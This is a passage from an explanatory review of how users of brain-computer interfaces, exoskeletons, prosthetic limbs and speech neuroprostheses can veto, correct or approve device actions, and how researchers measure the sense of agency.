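At these rates, if the user rested 100 times and wanted the hand to stay still, the brain signal would wrongly start a movement 17 times. If the user noticed each false start and glanced aside, the eye signal would stop about 16 of them. Using the brain signal for the veto as well would stop only 11, and more slowly. The brain signal's false alarm rate varied greatly among the seven men, so some users would depend on the veto far more than others.

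Crea and colleagues argue that every brain-controlled device will need a veto, because no decoder is reliable enough to rule out false starts. In their system, users could glance left at any time to reset the exoskeleton to its initial state, though the study did not test how practical or reliable this was. A reset also has to take into account [what the arm is holding](#).

In *Feasibility and Safety of Bilateral Hybrid EEG/EOG Brain/Neural–Machine Interaction*, Nann, Peekhaus and colleagues (2020) timed how quickly users could veto a movement. Eight healthy people and four with tetraplegia controlled two hand exoskeletons shown on a screen. A glance lasting more than a second switched between the left and right hands, and a shorter one stopped the current movement. If the system detected a stop and another command at once, the stop took priority. Each hand took two seconds to close, so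 the researchers defined safe control as stopping every unintended movement within that time. Everyone met the standard except one participant with tetraplegia.

The two-second limit suits a slow exoskeleton, but a hand that closed in half a second would finish before most users could respond. The participants also knew that stop instructions would come, and responded to them on a screen. Someone talking over dinner would first have to notice that the hand was moving.

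In *The Berlin bimanual test for stroke survivors (BeBiT-S)*, Vermehren, Colucci and colleagues (2025) tested a successor to this system with 15 stroke survivors on ten everyday tasks that need two hands, such as opening a jar. The exoskeleton, which again used sideways glances to open the hand and stop unintended closing, raised their average score from 49.5 to 64.6 out of 100. The study was designed to validate the set of tasks, so it is better evidence that people can use such a system than that the veto is fast enough.

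It also shows that some users might be left without a veto. Nine of the 24 people recruited did not complete the exoskeleton session. Three could not follow the control method, and one could not make the eye movements. Two others scored lower with the exoskeleton than without it, falling from 87 to 78 and from 95 to 74, so the most useful override for them may be to take it off.

### Catching an error in the brain

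The brain's reaction to a mistake might provide a faster veto. When people see something go wrong, their brains automatically produce a characteristic electrical response called an error-related potential. Andres Salazar-Gomez and colleagues used this response in *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals* (2017). A person wearing an electrode cap watched a robot choose between two objects. If the software detected the response as the robot began to reach, the robot switched to the other object.

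This approach is appealing because the observer does not have to learn a command or remember to give it. The software classified the signal within a few hundredths of a second, but it made too many mistakes to be relied on alone. When it misread the observer, the robot's wrong response provoked a second error signal, and including that signal in later analysis greatly improved detection. In a follow-up study, observers could also correct the robot with hand gestures, detected from the forearm muscles. The robot then chose the correct target 97% of the time, up from about 70%. The gestures require a working arm, which many BCI users do not have.

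Switching to the other object is also an easy correction because there are only two. With ten cups on the table, an error signal would show that the robot had chosen wrongly but not which cup the person wanted, so it would be safer for the robot to stop and ask. An error signal could also reflect surprise at something else, such as a door slamming, so a device that responded to every one would stop often.

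Even able-bodied people can cancel their own movements only up to a certain point. Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues measured this limit in *The Point of No Return in Vetoing Self-Initiated Movements* (2016). Participants pressed a foot pedal whenever they liked while a computer monitored their brain activity. When it detected signs that they were about to move, it turned on a red light as a signal to stop. Participants could often cancel a movement that their brain had already begun to prepare. If the light came on less than about 200 milliseconds before the movement, they could not prevent the movement from starting, though they could sometimes stop it before the pedal went down.

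A BCI cannot match that last-moment control. Crea and colleagues note that the brain's response typically appears about 300 milliseconds after a person detects an error, which is longer than the 200 milliseconds before the point of no return. They suggest that a brain-based veto could become feasible if researchers identified the brain activity that accompanies vetoing. Until then, a brain signal can interrupt an action that takes a second or two, but not a quicker one. Designers can make more actions interruptible by slowing them down or adding a pause before anything hard to undo. A person's responsibility for [an action they failed to veto](#) depends partly on whether the device gave them enough time to stop it.

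### Hands that close by themselves

Users of prosthetic hands have a more dependable signal than most BCI users, because electrodes on the skin can record the remaining forearm muscles. But they can't feel what the hand is holding, so someone holding a paper cup with a standard prosthesis has to judge the grip by eye, which takes concentration.

*Shared Human–Robot Proportional Control of a Dexterous Myoelectric Prosthesis* (2019), by Katie Zhuang, Silvestro Micera and colleagues at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), describes a prosthetic hand controlled jointly by its user and an algorithm. The user moved individual fingers with muscle signals. Once the hand touched an object, the algorithm could take over and shape the fingers around it to maximize contact. EPFL reported that the hand could respond to a slipping object within 400 milliseconds, before the user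 would realize that it was slipping. In tests with three amputees and seven people with intact arms, the algorithm's assistance greatly increased the number of successful grasps and how long users could hold an object.

In this arrangement, the user controls the free movements and the algorithm controls the grip. To release an object, the user has to signal an intention to open the hand. This release command is the override, and the algorithm must distinguish it from a stray muscle twitch, the same problem that Muelling and colleagues faced with their robotic arm.

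In *Shared Human-Machine Control of an Intelligent Bionic Hand* (2025), Marshall Trout, Jacob George and colleagues at the University of Utah fitted a commercial prosthetic hand with pressure and proximity sensors, so each finger could detect an object before touching it. An AI controller moved each finger to the point of contact while the user controlled the grasp through muscle signals. The system combined the two commands throughout the grasp in a weighted sum, with weights that changed during the movement.

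Because the user's command stays in the sum, the user can squeeze harder or let go without switching off the automation, though how easily depends on the weights, as in the cup example. The algorithm also has a narrower task than the UCLA copilot. It helps the fingers meet an object the user has already reached for, so it has fewer chances to pursue the wrong goal.

Shared control made the grip more secure and more precise. It also reduced the mental effort of using the hand, which matters to someone who wears a prosthesis all day. The participants included people with intact arms and four amputees, some of whom used the hand for everyday tasks such as drinking from a cup. [Separate measures of agency](#) are needed to tell whether the hand also feels more like the wearer's own. A longer trial at home would show how often people want the automation off.

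### Legs and the time for a step

A leg swings forward in less than half a second during ordinary walking, but the average eye command in Crea and colleagues' study took three times as long. The foot would land before a wearer could notice a wrong movement and veto it. Users of powered legs therefore need most of their control before the step begins.

Many computerized knees let the wearer choose a mode for activities such as cycling or standing, using a phone app, a remote control or a set movement of the leg. Within a mode, the wearer influences the knee through the hip and the rest of the body, for example by slowing down or shifting weight. These movements guide the knee more than they override it, and cutting the power mid-step is rarely a safe way to override it.

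Powered legs add a motor that can lift the body up a stair or push it forward, so a wrong guess about the next step matters more. In *Intuitive Control of a Powered Prosthetic Leg During Ambulation* (2015), Levi Hargrove and colleagues tested a powered leg with seven people who had lost a leg at or above the knee. The leg's controller predicted whether the next step would be on level ground, a slope or stairs. With mechanical sensors alone, it was wrong 14.1% of the time. Adding signals from the thigh muscles and information from earlier in the stride reduced the error rate to 7.9%.

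Muscle signals convey the wearer's intention to the controller before the foot lands, without a button or separate command. They reduced the need for an override, but roughly one prediction in 13 is still wrong, leaving the wearer to recover by balance or with a handrail. Mistaking level ground for a gentle slope may not cause a stumble, because the leg behaves similarly on both, but mistaking it for a descending staircase is more dangerous.

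Another approach returns control of the gait to the wearer's nervous system. In *Continuous Neural Control of a Bionic Limb Restores Biomimetic Gait* (2024), Hyungeun Song, Hugh Herr and colleagues tested a powered ankle with people who had lost a leg below the knee. Seven of them had undergone surgery that reconnects pairs of opposing muscles, which restores some sensation of the missing joint's movement. Their muscle signals drove the ankle continuously, without an algorithm choosing among preset gaits. Their top walking speed was 41% higher than that of seven people with conventional amputations using the same ankle, and they adapted to slopes, stairs and obstacles. This approach leaves the wearer fewer automated decisions to override, but it depends on suitable surgery, so people who already wear a powered leg can't get it through a software update alone.

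## Approving what a speech interface says

A speech interface can hold a sentence on a screen until its user approves it, whereas a powered leg can finish a wrong step before its wearer can react. Waiting for approval slows a conversation, and it helps only if the user notices what is wrong with the sentence and has a practical way to fix it.

### From brain activity to text

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles. He used a speech brain–computer interface (BCI) at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years. Its 256 electrodes recorded from the part of the brain that controls the speech muscles. As he tried to speak, a neural network estimated every 80 milliseconds the probability that he was producing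 each of 39 English speech sounds, or silence.

A language model that had learned from text which words tend to follow one another then searched for the word sequences that best fitted those estimates. Its vocabulary contained more than 125,000 words. A larger language model ranked the leading candidates, taking his recent sentences into account. Language models also help interfaces that do not decode speech. Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis*, used one to improve sentences that people typed by attempting finger movements.

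A language model fixes many decoding errors, but it can also replace a word that the decoder got right. Suppose a user wants to say "I bought a goat". Going by brain activity alone, the decoder gives "goat" a probability of 60% and "coat" 40%. People buy coats more often than goats, so the language model gives "coat" a probability of 0.9% after "I bought a", and "goat" only 0.1%. A common way to combine the two is:

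combined score = decoder probability × (language model probability)^α

The number α sets how much the language model counts. If α is 1, the result is:

| Word | Decoder | Language model | Combined score | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| goat | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0.0006 | 14% |
| coat | 0.40 | 0.009 | 0.0036 | 86% |

The screen shows "I bought a coat". It would show "goat" only if α were below about 0.18, but the language model would then fix fewer genuine errors. Context can help more. If the user has just been talking about a farm, the language model might rate the two words as equally likely, and the screen would show "goat".

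The man with ALS describes something similar in the supplement to *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (2026), where he blames most of his completely wrong sentences on "my obsession about trying to get the exact right word". He adds that the decoder works less well on sentences of three words or fewer because they give it less context.

### From attempted speech to spoken sentence

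The review *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) distinguishes control over whether speech is released from control over how it is expressed. The home system offered both. In *A Personalized and Adaptable User Interface*, Peracha, Iacobacci and colleagues (2026) describe how they developed the system's controls with the participant.

| Stage | What he could do | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | Attempt to speak, which the system detected automatically, or turn detection off | A false detection could put unintended words on the screen |
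| Stopping | Select "Done" or wait six seconds | Waiting slows the conversation |
| Choosing | Pick another of the likeliest sentences | The right sentence may not be on the list |
| Correcting | Replace, add or delete words, or type them on an on-screen keyboard | Corrections often took longer than saying the sentence |
| Approving | Have the sentence read aloud or typed into his computer | People nearby might already have read it |

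The last limitation is that words appeared on the screen while he was still attempting the sentence, so his approval controlled the voice and the computer but not what someone beside him could see. A "privacy mode" stopped the system from saving data, though it continued to decode his speech.

He usually selected the buttons by looking at them. Like the sideways glance that stops an exoskeleton, this signal did not depend on the decoder he was checking. But it worked only while the eye tracker could detect his eyes. About three or four times a week he turned off the sentence-rating step, either because his chair was too far from the tracker or he needed to talk quickly in an emergency.

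### Accuracy and the cost of correction

When the man tried to voice prompted sentences, the system decoded more than 99% of words correctly, at about 31 words per minute. When he mouthed them silently, which he found less tiring, it decoded 96.5% correctly, at about 50 words per minute. The review *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* cites an earlier system that was faster, at 62 words per minute, but much less accurate, with 23.8% of words wrong for a vocabulary of the same size.

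Everyday conversation was harder. The man communicated 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words per minute. He rated 53.3% of them entirely correct without changes, corrected another 12.9%, and rated 26.1% mostly correct. The remaining 8% or so were incorrect. His sentences averaged about 11 words, so if each word independently had a 96.5% chance of being right, about two-thirds would have been entirely correct.

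In the earliest version of the interface, the user had to repeat the whole sentence if one word was wrong. Peracha and colleagues then added a list of alternative sentences, and later a way to change individual words. With the final version, he fully corrected 59% of the sentences he tried to fix, up from 40% with the first correction screen, but his average time on each rose from 19 to 62 seconds.

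His successful word-by-word corrections took an average of 46 seconds per sentence. Those sentences averaged 18 words, which take about 19 seconds to say at his usual speed. Correcting a sentence may be worth the time in a work report, but it would hold up most conversations for too long, and a listener can often understand a sentence with one wrong word. He counted a sentence as "mostly correct" if at least two-thirds of it was right, so a sentence with that rating could still have contained a serious mistake.

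### Inner speech and an imagined password

Approval is especially important if the system might decode words that the user never meant to say. Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, found that imagined speech can be decoded from the brain's speech-motor regions. *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses* had suggested that imagined speech probably bypasses most of these regions, which would have provided some protection. Kunz, Krasa and colleagues studied four people with ALS or a stroke, including the man with the home system. Imagined words produced a weaker version of the brain activity that accompanied attempted words, and even decoders trained only on attempted speech could decode imagined sentences better than chance.

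Kunz and colleagues also looked for inner speech that they had not asked for. One participant memorized three arrows, waited, and then moved a joystick in the same directions. The researchers could decode the directions better than chance from activity in a speech area while she waited, probably because she was silently repeating something like "up, right, up". They could not decode what she had memorized when it was only one arrow, or a line drawing that she could remember as a picture.

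Two other participants silently counted colored shapes, and the decoded numbers tended to rise as they counted. The decoder also produced more words when participants thought about something verbal, such as a film quote, than when they tried to clear their minds. Most of this output was gibberish, and the researchers could not decode complete, intelligible sentences from free thought.

The researchers tested two safeguards. The first is for people who communicate by attempting to speak. The researchers trained a decoder on both attempted and imagined sentences, but labeled the imagined ones as silence. The decoder learned to ignore inner speech while remaining about as accurate on attempted speech. Inner speech produces a weaker signal and lacks a pattern of activity that accompanies the intention to move. This pattern can help a decoder tell the two apart. The researchers tested this safeguard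 only on recordings, not in live use.

That training would not suit someone who communicates through imagined speech, because it would block the intended message too. For these users, the researchers tried a password, so the system produced nothing unless it first detected the imagined word "chittychittybangbang", which people are unlikely to think by accident. One participant tested it live on 40 sentences, each with and without the password. The system responded correctly in 79 of 80 trials.

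With so few trials, the true error rate could be as high as about 7%. Also, the participant was imagining sentences on cue, which may be easier for the system to handle than a day of wandering thoughts.

The password controls when the system produces words, but not whether they are correct. In the study's live tests of imagined speech, the system got 14% to 33% of words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary, and 26% to 54% with 125,000 words. At those rates, the user would have to check almost every sentence. The participants still preferred imagined speech because it took less physical effort, so they could benefit substantially from better accuracy.

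Reading and listening also activate parts of the brain that speech decoders use. *Implications of shared motor and perceptual activations on the sensorimotor cortex* reports no false activations with two people in 63.2 minutes of testing that included both activities. This is encouraging, but still compatible with a rate of up to about three false activations an hour.

### Speaking without a delay

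Some interfaces turn brain activity directly into sound. *An instantaneous voice-synthesis neuroprosthesis* (2025) describes one that let a man with ALS change his intonation and sing short melodies. According to *A neural brain implant provides near instantaneous speech*, the delay is about 10 milliseconds, and he could also say "um" and made-up words because the system has no fixed vocabulary. Without a word list, it cannot replace "goat" with a more common word such as "coat".

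*A streaming brain-to-voice neuroprosthesis to restore naturalistic communication* describes a system that decodes speech in steps of 80 milliseconds, which is too fast for the user to check each word before it is spoken. Listeners hear a mistake at the same moment as the user, who can only stop or try again, as people do in ordinary speech.

The main safeguard therefore has to be accurate detection of whether the user is trying to speak. *Full‐Stack Architectures for Intelligent Brain‐Computer Interfaces*, a review, reports that the instantaneous system effectively suppressed unwanted sounds during coughing and nearby conversations. A mute control that does not depend on the speech decoder would add protection. A device could also offer both instantaneous and pre-approved output, so the user could approve the text of an email but still make a joke at the right moment.

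### Accepting words from a chatbot

Bradford Smith, the third person to receive a Neuralink implant, has ALS and cannot speak. He uses the implant to control a computer cursor. Tangermann's *Nonverbal Elon Stan* reports that Smith used the chatbot Grok to draft replies on X. "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft," Smith said. CIOTechOutlook's *Third Neuralink Patient Communicates Despite Being Nonverbal with ALS* describes a Neuralink chat app that listens to a conversation and suggests replies for him in a clone of his old voice.

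A user who corrects a decoding error, such as "coat" for "goat", already has a sentence in mind and can check the screen against it, but a user choosing from a chatbot's suggested replies may not have decided what to say. The usual measure of accuracy, the share of words decoded wrongly, does not capture whether someone choosing a suggestion would have said the same thing without it. Accepting one may also take a single click, while writing a reply with a cursor takes many, so a user might accept a suggestion that only roughly matches what they think.

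A user correcting a sentence can also accept a word he did not intend. The home system uses a language model to suggest replacements that fit the sentence, so a user who wants "goat" might settle for "sheep" because it is on the list.

In *From Neurons to Conversation*, Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026) regard text completed by a model as a joint expression of the user and the model. They call for interfaces that show how confident the system is and let users undo its output or opt out of assistance. An interface could also record which words the user composed and which they accepted from the model. This record would help if someone later disputed responsibility for the words.

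### Asking only when there is doubt

Checking every sentence is tiring, so an interface might prompt the user for confirmation only when the decoder is likely to be wrong. This would require well-calibrated confidence scores, meaning that about 90% of the words given a probability of 90% are correct.

Current decoders do not meet this standard. *Prototyping Co-Control Brain–Computer Interfaces Through Brain-to-Text* found that their confidence scores do not reliably separate correct predictions from incorrect ones. *Probabilistic Co-Control in Brain-Computer Interfaces* traces part of the problem to a common training method, in which the decoder learns both to identify speech sounds and to determine when each one occurs. Overconfident predictions help it determine the timing. Training the decoder on the two tasks in separate stages made its confidence more reliable without reducing its accuracy.

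A language model can add to the problem. In the goat example, the combined score gave the wrong word 86%, even though the brain activity favored the right one. *Confidence-Ordering Reversal under Contextual Priors in Neural Decoding* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) examines this effect in existing recordings made with sensors outside the head. In one dataset, with 27 participants, the software had to identify which of 1,464 speech clips matched the brain activity. Adding context from earlier in the sentence raised its accuracy from 44% to 59%.

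The software's confidence seemed informative overall. A randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one 87% of the time. But confidence was misleading when brain activity alone had ranked the correct clip between 21st and 50th. In these cases, answers that were still wrong after context was added had higher confidence than corrected answers about 61% of the time. In nearly half of all remaining errors, brain activity alone had ranked the correct clip below 20th.

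Zhang and Liu got better results by also considering the scores from brain activity and context separately. Their software could then offer a short list of answers in 74.5% of cases, up from 56.7%, while 92% of the lists still included the correct clip. A speech interface could use the same approach to offer a choice between "goat" and "coat" when the decoder and the language model give different answers. This may be harder with the system Zhang, He and colleagues describe in *Decoding Inner Speech with an End-to-End Brain-to-Text Neural Interface*. It uses a single network to turn brain activity into sentences and may not provide two scores to compare.

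A system can also withhold its output when its confidence is low. In *Confidence-Aware Neural Decoding of Overt Speech from EEG*, Kim, Ko and Lee (2025) built this option into a decoder for spoken commands that uses scalp electrodes. In conversation, a brief request to repeat a word may be better than a fluent sentence the user did not intend.

The user's brain activity can also reveal errors. Hou, Iacobacci and colleagues (2025) found in *Error encoding in human speech motor cortex* that activity in the speech area changed when users saw a wrong word on the screen. This let the interface identify its own errors with up to 86% accuracy.

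An accuracy of 86% may still be too low for automatic interruptions. If the system gets 10 words wrong in every 1,000, and the error signal classifies right and wrong words equally accurately, the signal would catch about 9 of the errors but also flag about 139 correct words, roughly 16 false alarms for each error caught. The signal would be more useful for highlighting doubtful words, which the user could ignore without interrupting the conversation.

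## The sense of agency and how it is measured

The sense of agency is the experience of causing an action or its effects. A person who accepts a chatbot's suggested reply, for example, may feel that the words are their own or that the machine answered for them. This sense matters for override because people usually stop a device when something feels wrong. Someone who mistakes a movement that an algorithm produced for their own has no reason to veto it, and someone who feels no control may interrupt a device that is working well.

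### Feeling in control and being in control

People can feel in control of a movement that an algorithm made. A user of the UCLA copilot who steers a robotic arm toward a block may feel that they picked it up, although the algorithm began and finished the grasp. People can also control a movement without feeling that they do. If a decoder reads a user's intention correctly but the cursor responds seconds later, the cursor can seem to move by itself.

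Ownership is the sense that a limb is part of one's own body. *Prosthetic embodiment* (Zbinden, Lendaro and Ortiz-Catalan, 2022) treats ownership and agency as separate parts of the experience of using an artificial limb. If a nurse lifts a patient's arm, the patient feels that the arm is theirs but not that they moved it. Someone moving a cursor can feel that they are moving it without feeling that it is part of their body.

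Autonomy is the capacity to decide and act on one's own reasons. *Mapping the Dimensions of Agency* (Schönau, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a person who becomes more impulsive after deep brain stimulation without noticing the change. Each impulsive act may feel like the person's own, even if the stimulation has weakened their ability to govern themselves. Conversely, a patient who chooses an adaptive stimulator after careful thought acts autonomously, but will probably never feel that they cause its adjustments.

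People also disagree about whether BCI users are responsible for what they do through the device, whatever the user feels. A German survey described in the journal editorial *Understanding Technology, Changing the World* (2021) found strong support for holding users responsible. Users apparently tend to deny responsibility, at least when an action fails or causes harm.

### Matching prediction with feedback

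The best-known explanation of the sense of agency is the comparator model. When a person reaches for a cup, the brain sends a command to the muscles and uses a copy of that command to predict how the movement will look and feel. It then compares the prediction with the feedback from the eyes, skin and joints. If the two match, the person feels that they made the movement, and a mismatch weakens that feeling.

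Delay can disturb the match between expected and actual feedback. With ordinary movements, delays of 150 to 300 milliseconds can noticeably weaken the sense of agency, according to research cited in *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions* (Evans, Gale and colleagues, 2015).

The effect of hidden assistance is harder to predict. An algorithm that corrects a robotic arm's path makes the arm depart from the user's command, which should weaken agency, but it may also bring the arm closer to the user's goal. *Modified sensory feedback enhances the sense of agency during continuous body movements* (Aoyagi, Wen and colleagues, 2021) tested this with healthy people who moved a virtual object by hand while a visual delay or a one-kilogram weight on the wrist disturbed their control. Participants felt more agency when the software displayed the object halfway between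 where their hand was and where it should have been.

A simple comparison of command and movement does not easily explain that result. *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency* (Caspar, De Beir and colleagues, 2021) describes another account, cue integration, in which the brain infers agency from several sources of information at once, possibly including whether the action achieved its goal. Both accounts suggest that agency should be weaker with a BCI than with a hand, because a BCI user usually gets no feedback from moving muscles and joints.

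### Asking people whether they were in control

The most direct way to measure agency is to ask participants for a yes-or-no answer or a rating after each action. Psychologists call this considered response the judgment of agency. One weakness is that participants may say what they think the researcher expects, as *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* points out.

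Evans and colleagues asked this question while giving people misleading feedback. Their participants, eight in one study and seven in another, wore electrode caps and imagined clasping their left or right hand to move a cursor in that direction. The researchers had excluded people who could not learn to control the cursor. After each trial, participants answered yes or no when asked whether they had felt in control.

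| Cursor's behavior | Trials with a "yes" answer |
|---|---|
| Followed the decoder without added delay | 84% |
| Followed the decoder 3.75 seconds late | 58% |
| Moved opposite to the decoder's output | 20–34%, depending on the delay |
| Moved at random | 39% on average |

On average, participants felt in control on more than a third of the trials in which their brain activity had no influence on the cursor, but this proportion varied widely between people. In the second study, delays of up to one second had no measurable effect, perhaps because the participants had learned to use a system that was already slow and unreliable.

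The answers depended mainly on how often the cursor moved in the direction the participant had been told to aim for. In the first study, people were about equally likely to answer yes or no when the cursor moved the right way for 62% to 68% of the trial, whether it followed the decoder's output or reversed it. The decoder's accuracy explained only 0.07% of the remaining variation. When the decoder was mostly wrong, reversing its output could make people feel more in control, because the cursor then went where they wanted.

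Designers can easily obtain high agency ratings, but such ratings are hard to interpret. *Mine Works Better* describes an experiment in which adding fake successes raised the apparent success rate from 80% to 90% and participants' agency ratings from 3.1 to 4.6 out of 7. It also cites evidence that flattering feedback helped people who had been controlling a BCI poorly but worsened the later performance of people who had been doing well.

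### Seeing one movement and feeling another

Evans and colleagues' participants had only the cursor to judge by, because their hands stayed still. In *Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces*, Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues (2022) restored some feedback from the body for one man with tetraplegia, who had used an implanted BCI for two years. Its 96 electrodes recorded from the hand area of his motor cortex. When the decoder detected one of four intended movements, such as opening the hand, electrical stimulation of his forearm muscles could carry it out.

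A screen hid the participant's real hand and showed a virtual one in its place, so the researchers could control what he saw and what he felt separately. In half of the trials, they gave him the opposite of the movement he intended. Over 844 trials, he reported whether he had been in control. When only the visual feedback was informative, he said yes in 93.8% of trials when the virtual hand moved correctly and 5.2% when it did the opposite. When only the feedback from his muscles was informative, he said yes in 97.5% of trials with the correct movement and 8.8% with the opposite one.

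The researchers then combined the two kinds of feedback.

| What he saw | What he felt | Trials with a "yes" answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intended movement | Intended movement | 100% |
| Opposite movement | Intended movement | 68.9% |
| Intended movement | Opposite movement | 52.2% |
| Opposite movement | Opposite movement | 7.6% |

Feeling the right movement mattered somewhat more than seeing it. This fits Evans and colleagues' finding that vision dominates when the body gives no feedback. Someone who can feel a device move may also be better at noticing its mistakes. Artificial sensation could help people who have lost feeling in a limb. *Artificial vibrotactile feedback elicits neural correlates of sense of agency* (Martín Muñoz, Berberich and colleagues, 2026) found that artificial vibration can produce brain responses associated with agency.

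The feedback also changed the brain signals the BCI depended on. After the hand moved, activity in the motor cortex resembled the movement the man felt more than the one he had intended. When he felt the wrong movement, the decoder's output shifted toward it. A user's intention might therefore be hardest to decode just when they need to correct a wrong movement. This is another reason to send a veto through a separate signal, such as a glance to the side.

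The results come from one expert user. He had some remaining sensation in his arms and may have learned to recognize particular movements from how the electrical stimulation felt on his skin.

*Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* (Bertoni, Noel and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed the trials in which the participant saw one movement and felt another. Whether the seen or the felt movement was correct explained little about his answers. A slow brain rhythm in the half second before the movement helped predict his answers, so the same device behavior could feel different depending on his brain state beforehand.

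### Measuring agency through time

Intentional binding is an indirect measure of agency. When people act voluntarily, they tend to judge the action and its effect as closer together in time than when something else causes the movement. In the classic version of the task, they watch a clock face and report when they pressed a key and when they heard the tone that followed. In a simpler version, they estimate the delay between the two in milliseconds. Researchers use these tasks to try to capture the feeling of agency before people have reflected on it, without asking them about control.

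Caspar and colleagues used the simpler version to compare a person's own hand with a robotic one. Their first study analyzed data from 27 people, who pressed a key with a finger and estimated the delay before a tone. They then did the same with a robotic hand that pressed the key when an electrode cap detected an imagined hand movement. The average estimates did not differ between the two hands, and a statistical comparison favored no difference by about five to one. Caspar and colleagues concluded that a lack of feedback from the body did not reduce the feeling of agency.

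However, the averages combine two opposite differences. At the shortest delay, people estimated 210 milliseconds with their own hand and 290 with the robotic one. At the longest, they estimated 624 and 541. Estimates with the robotic hand were closer to the middle, which might mean only that people were less sure of the timing. They always used the robotic hand second and were much more tired by the end.

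The study also had no condition in which the hand moved without the participant's intention, so, as Caspar and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot establish how much agency people felt with the robotic hand. Bertoni and colleagues included such a condition in an experiment with the same man who had the implant. He watched a clock and reported when his hand moved. He placed voluntary movements about 498 milliseconds before they happened, and randomly triggered movements about 384 milliseconds before. The 114-millisecond difference suggests that voluntary movements seemed closer to the intention behind them. The usual test instead measures the time between a movement and its effect.

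Researchers disagree about what binding shows. *Measuring embodiment*, a review of methods for prosthetic devices, treats binding as a measure of how much agency a person experiences. But *Interplay of Agency and Ownership* found strong binding with an artificial hand even in one condition where another agent performed the action. It notes that some of the effect might come from how the brain combines signals from different senses, rather than from agency or intention.

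Caspar and colleagues' second study gives another reason for caution. Participants used the robotic hand on two days, estimated the delay, and rated to what extent the hand had moved by their own will. Higher ratings went with shorter estimates, as the theory predicts, but the correlation was only about 0.11, so each measure accounted for roughly 1% of the variation in the other. The two measures may capture different aspects of agency, or binding may be a very noisy measure of it.

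Binding may be an even less reliable measure of agency when the partner is a machine. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, a 2026 study, found that binding reflected the sense of agency when two people performed a joint task, but not when a person performed it with a computer. A study of AI assistance that relied on binding alone could therefore miss a change in people's sense of agency.

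Caspar and colleagues' direct ratings are easier to interpret. People whose brain activity the software classified more accurately felt more in control of the robotic hand, although nobody had told them their scores. This appears to contradict Evans and colleagues, probably because Caspar's robotic hand always followed the decoder, so a better decoder also made it move when people wanted. Evans and colleagues had deliberately broken that link. In normal use, then, feeling in control can be a reasonable guide to how well a BCI works, but it is a poor one when an algorithm corrects the result without the user's knowledge.

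### Increasing the assistance

Recent experiments have varied how much the machine assists the user. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), 24 people grasped objects with a robotic arm that combined their commands with an algorithm's. More assistance weakened their sense of agency. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (2026) describes this as a basic trade-off, because assistance also tends to make people faster and more successful.

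A simpler task isolates the effect of the user's share of control. In *The effects of prediction errors and movement speed on pseudo-haptic sensations*, also from 2026, 23 people moved a cursor that followed their movements to varying degrees. Each increase in their share of control greatly increased their sense of agency, while the cursor's speed made little difference overall. This share resembles the user's weight in the blending formula for a robotic arm, so giving the algorithm more weight probably reduces the user's sense of agency, a loss that task scores don't show.

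The timing of help also matters. *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses* (Davis, Abbott and Stuart, 2025) tested 20 people without limb loss on a simulated prosthetic gripper. Participants closed the gripper by moving a shoulder, through a cable that let them feel the grip force. When an object began to slip, they had to stop it as quickly as possible. In seven conditions, software also closed the gripper, starting between 0 and 600 milliseconds after the slip began. In an eighth, participants had no help. Afterward, they rated four statements about control and responsibility, giving a total score from 4 to 28.

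Agency was higher when the help came close to the time when people would have reacted anyway, typically 200 to 300 milliseconds after the slip. People knew that the software was assisting them, and with this later help they still stopped the object sooner than without any. However, the simulated object could fall at half a meter per second, so each extra tenth of a second of delay could let it drop another five centimeters. Most users would presumably prefer earlier help when holding a cup of hot coffee.

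Well-timed help from a device may preserve people's sense of agency partly because they mistake the device's actions for their own. That makes the device pleasant to use, but it could also make the device's errors harder to recognize. But Davis and colleagues cite evidence that people who lose their sense of agency through automation become less motivated, take less responsibility and are less prepared to deal with problems.

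These findings seem to conflict with those of Aoyagi and colleagues, whose participants felt more agency when software corrected their movements. Davis and colleagues cite earlier research that may explain the difference: help tends to increase the sense of agency when delays or other disturbances make a system hard to control, but may not when people already feel firmly in control. If so, the same assistance could make someone using a noisy BCI feel more capable but make someone using a good joystick feel overruled. Experiments with healthy volunteers using reliable controls would then exaggerate how much agency people with paralysis lose to assistance.

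### A map of agency, tested on a stimulator

Schönau and colleagues argue that questions about controlling movement cover only part of what a neural device can change. They define agency more broadly, as the capacity to put one's intentions into effect, and divide the experience of it into four connected dimensions. Each depends on an ability that a device could support or weaken.

In one of their hypothetical cases, Cora, a 28-year-old, has a closed-loop stimulator to treat her severe depression. At a funeral, the device detects a pattern of brain activity and increases its stimulation, so she does not feel sad. Each heading in the map prompts a different question about this event.

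| Dimension | Ability | Question for Cora |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Exercising intentional control | Does she control her own behavior if the device affects her motivation? |
| Privacy | Negotiating access | Who can see the recordings, and what do they reveal about her mood? |
| Authenticity | Connecting one's past, present and future self | Does her calm fit with the person she was and wants to be? |
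| Trust | Trusting oneself to interpret feedback | Does the absence of sadness tell her anything about how she felt toward the person who died? |

Concerns about privacy apply well to a stimulator because an implant can record brain activity whether or not its owner notices. The man in Virginia whose recordings cast doubt on his fitness to drive had this problem. Concerns about authenticity also apply, but Cora has to notice a change before it can trouble her, and her friends might notice it first.

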